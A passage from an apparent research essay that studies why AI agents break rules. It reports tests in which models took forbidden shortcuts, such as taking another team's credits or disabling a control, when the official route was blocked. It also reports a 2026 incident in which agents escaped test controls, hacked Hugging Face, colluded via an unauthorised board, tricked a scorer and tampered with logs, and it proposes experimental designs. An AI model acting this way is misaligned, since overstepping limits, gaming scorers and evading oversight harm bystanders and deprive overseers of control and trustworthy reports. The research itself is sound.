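| The same, with success described as critical | 4 |
| Critical success and a threat to existence | 3 |
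| Rules about the shortcut left vague | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

Blocking the official route had by far the largest effect, raising the rate from 1.9% to 17.6%. The models seldom took a permitted shortcut that didn't help, which suggests that they took shortcuts because the shortcuts were useful. The researchers had other models review all 86 cases, and these reviewers found that in 83 the model had clearly used the shortcut to get its task done. In 74 of those 83, it had tried the official route first.

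The tests don't show that models are indifferent to how much is at stake, because the official route was open in the versions with higher stakes. Models with an open route finished almost every task, and under any sensible decision rule, higher stakes give an agent no reason to break the rules if following them works just as well. Testing whether the size of the danger matters would have required raising the stakes with the official route blocked, which none of the eight versions did.

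Models also differed widely under the same pressure. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro together accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had none. When the official route was blocked in the cloud credit task, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from the other team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

Instructions could reduce the problem without removing the pressure. In a small follow-up, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. Each of three changes reduced this to 4 of 18: a reminder to report obstacles instead of breaking the rules, a clearer statement of the rule, and an official way to report the obstacle that counted as finishing the task.

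Role-play is a less likely explanation here than in the survival and nuclear games. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found only 11 runs in which a model clearly indicated it might be in a test, although models in other runs may have suspected this without writing it down. The tasks also contained no rival to remove. At worst, the models took another team's resources or disabled a control, because that was the way to finish the job.

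### An attack on a bystander

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models had escaped the controls meant to keep them off the internet during internal tests of their hacking skills. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for these tests. The models also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol.

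Two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating about 1,200 agents that had used an unauthorised message board when they were supposed to be working separately. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, the agents found within four hours a way to cheat on every task in one of the tests. They then worked together for days to trick the scoring program into accepting the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) attributes the attack on Hugging Face mainly to the agents trying to understand how the scorer worked.

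If that is right, fear was not why the agents attacked Hugging Face. The company wasn't competing with them or about to shut them down. The instruction to hack explains why they were ready to break into computers, but not why they chose a target outside their assigned tasks. The pressure to get a good score explains that choice better.

The incident is closer to the argument by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne about an agent that experiments to find out what controls its reward. The agents investigated how the scorer reached its verdict and tried to make it register a success they hadn't earned. METR's explanation of the attack doesn't require the later steps of that argument, where fear of rivals would come in as the agent secures its reward against anyone who might interfere.

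Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 7 and 13 July. The investigators also had to infer motives from what the agents did and wrote, so they may have missed reasons the agents never expressed. Even so, the incident is strong evidence that agents can seriously harm an outsider they don't see as a threat. A developer who watches only for signs of fear or hostility could therefore miss similar incidents.

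### Changing only the size of the threat

None of these tests varied a stated probability that a rival would stop the model. The experiment proposed earlier, in which a model gives up something to remove a stated chance of loss, could do this if the danger came from another program on the model's computers and the model could protect itself by shutting that program down. The researchers would lower the stated chance from 10% to one in a million and change nothing else. Shutting the program down would always work but would use up a thousandth of the task's value.

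A risk-neutral agent would remove the program only if the stated chance was above 1 in 1,000. An agent that weighted losses like Tversky and Kahneman's typical student would do so down to about 1 in 22,000, if their formula held for such small chances. Other explanations predict different patterns:

| Stated chance | Risk-neutral | Human weights | Any threat is enough | Acting out a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
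| 10% | removes | removes | removes | removes |
| 1% | removes | removes | removes | removes |
| 1 in 10,000 | leaves alone | removes | removes | removes |
| 1 in a million | leaves alone | leaves alone | removes | removes |
| Zero | leaves alone | leaves alone | leaves alone | removes |

The last row matters most for distinguishing fear from role-play. If a model removes a program that can't interfere with it, the model isn't responding to a threat, even if its reasoning sounds frightened.

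The official route should stay open throughout, so the model never has to remove the program just to finish its work. The prompt shouldn't mention survival or enemies, or present shutting the program down as the obvious choice. The model should be able to move its work to another computer for the same price and with the same protection. If it regularly chose to shut the other program down instead, protecting the task couldn't be its only reason.

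Tests also need to vary how much the model must give up to remove a rival. If the sacrifice is small enough, even a risk-neutral agent would act on a one-in-a-million threat, so acting on it wouldn't show a bias. A small sacrifice instead tests whether the model would remove a rival when the expected-value calculation favors it. Testing whether the model exaggerates small chances requires a large sacrifice.

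Because most models rarely break rules, a small experiment could easily miss the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the removal rate from 5% to 1%, researchers would need about 280 runs at each level, or 1,400 runs for all five. That is affordable, at least for short tasks, since Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues estimate that repeating their 1,680 runs would cost around $300.
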